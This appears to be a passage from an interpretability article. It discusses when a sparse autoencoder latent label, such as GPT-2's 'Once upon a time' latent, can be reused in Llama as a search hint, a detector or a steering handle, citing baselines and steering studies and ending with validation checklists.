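Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models still mostly responded to one or a few. A match between two latents that respond to "time" only at the end of the full phrase would therefore be more impressive than a match between two latents for the word "Once".

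The same comparison works for a single match. A researcher could train an SAE on a Llama with randomised weights and check whether latent 2150 has as good a match there as in the real model.

Korznikov and colleagues provide a different baseline with partly random SAEs. They keep the trained model but restrict what the SAE can learn. When they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, about 30% of the latents still had labels that scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance, so a convincing match in Llama's ordinary SAE should fit the concept clearly better than the best match in an SAE with a random encoder.

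### The same text, used differently

Two matched latents can pass all of these controls and still have different functions in their models. Any two perfect detectors of "Once upon a time" fire at the same places in a text, so their activity similarity is 1. But one model might use the information to predict the next comma, and the other to choose the past tense for the rest of the page.

Ognev and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence." They scored each shared latent in each model on how well the tokens it promotes matched the tokens that activate it, and on how strongly amplifying it raised the tokens it promotes. The correlation between models was only 0.52 for the first score and 0.48 for the second.

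They also encoded text with one model and used the shared latents to rebuild another model's activations. This recovered 92–96% of the second model's predictive performance, compared with 95–97% with its own latents, but it moved the predictions about twice as far from the originals as its own latents did. Here too, a story-opening latent is active on too few tokens to affect the averages.

### A search hint, a detector or a handle

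A label can be reused in three ways, and each needs different evidence in the new model.

| Use | What someone does with the label | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search hint | Decides which latents to examine first | Similar labels, a shared promoted token or a correlation above chance |
| Detector | Flags or counts texts on which the latent is active | Reliable activity on the phrase and few false alarms, on new text at natural frequencies |
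| Handle | Amplifies or removes the latent to change the output | A change that fits the label and is larger than random directions of the same size produce |

Weak evidence is enough to reuse a label as a hint, because a bad hint wastes only a few minutes. Using the latent as a detector requires much more evidence. If the latent is active on all of 60 new occurrences of the labelled phrase, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, but checking for false alarms takes thousands of other texts.

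A latent that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for steering the model toward it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents in Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a latent's strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they amplified the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to produce one of the promoted tokens.

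Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It produced coherent text about hair, so it is useful for steering even though it would be a poor detector of the word.

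Latents in the first half of the model generally had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Dropping those with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average number of promoted tokens in a short continuation from 0.5–0.6 to about 1.

Arad and colleagues report that, with this kind of selection, SAE steering scored two to three times as high as the published SAE results on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the best filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Prompting alone scored about 1.07 in both layers, so a handle is more useful for studying a latent than for controlling what the model writes.

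*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents whose activity best predicts a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it, and suggests also including latents created by feature splitting. If Llama's SAE has split a feature, it may be best to steer with several latents together.

The steering strength also has to be tested again in each new model or layer, because a setting that works in one may do nothing in another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of latents in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model didn't respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% in layer 36.

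### The story-opening latents

GPT-2's latent 2150 and Llama's latent 77341 have similar labels, and both promote " Upon". These similarities are enough to suggest latent 77341 as a starting point for anyone looking for the phrase in Llama.

A shared label isn't enough for a detector. GPT-2 latent 2150 is active on 0.013% of tokens and Llama latent 77341 on 0.006%. Even if the GPT-2 latent were active every time the Llama latent was, their similarity, counting activity only as on or off, would be at most √(0.006 / 0.013), or about 0.68, and at least half of the GPT-2 latent's activity would have no counterpart. This mismatch may be harmless, if one latent is active on more words of the phrase than the other, or it may mean that one label is too narrow.

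The shared token is also weak evidence of a shared effect, since in such an early layer of GPT-2 the token may just be the word the latent detects. If Arad and colleagues' results for Gemma carry over, latent 2150 is where detectors are common, and latent 77341 is in the middle of the model, where both scores tend to be low. Llama's latents 1645 and 10136 are late enough to be handles, but their promoted tokens don't fit the phrase. A high output score for latent 10136 would show only that it promotes tokens such as "ool".

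To use GPT-2's label for a detector in Llama, someone would still have to:

1. run both models on several hundred occurrences of the phrase and find which word activates each latent;
2. test both latents on near misses, including other sentences that begin with "Once";
3. measure on ordinary text how much of each latent's activity falls on the phrase;
4. compare the match with mismatched latents, a Llama with random weights and an SAE with a random encoder;
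5. repeat the measurements on documents that played no part in the search.

To use the label for a handle, they would have to:

1. remove latent 77341 and measure the change in the probability of " upon" after "Once", and of the usual next words after "time";
2. do the same with latent 2150 in GPT-2 and compare the changes;
3. amplify latent 77341 at several strengths and check whether Llama writes story openings that still make sense;
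4. repeat these tests with random directions of the same size.

If latent 77341 is active on every opening "Once", its label should include this, even if GPT-2's latent responds only to the full phrase. If latent 77341 passes the detection tests but removing it has no consistent effect, it can accurately be labelled "active on 'Once upon a time'" but not "makes the model begin a fairy tale".
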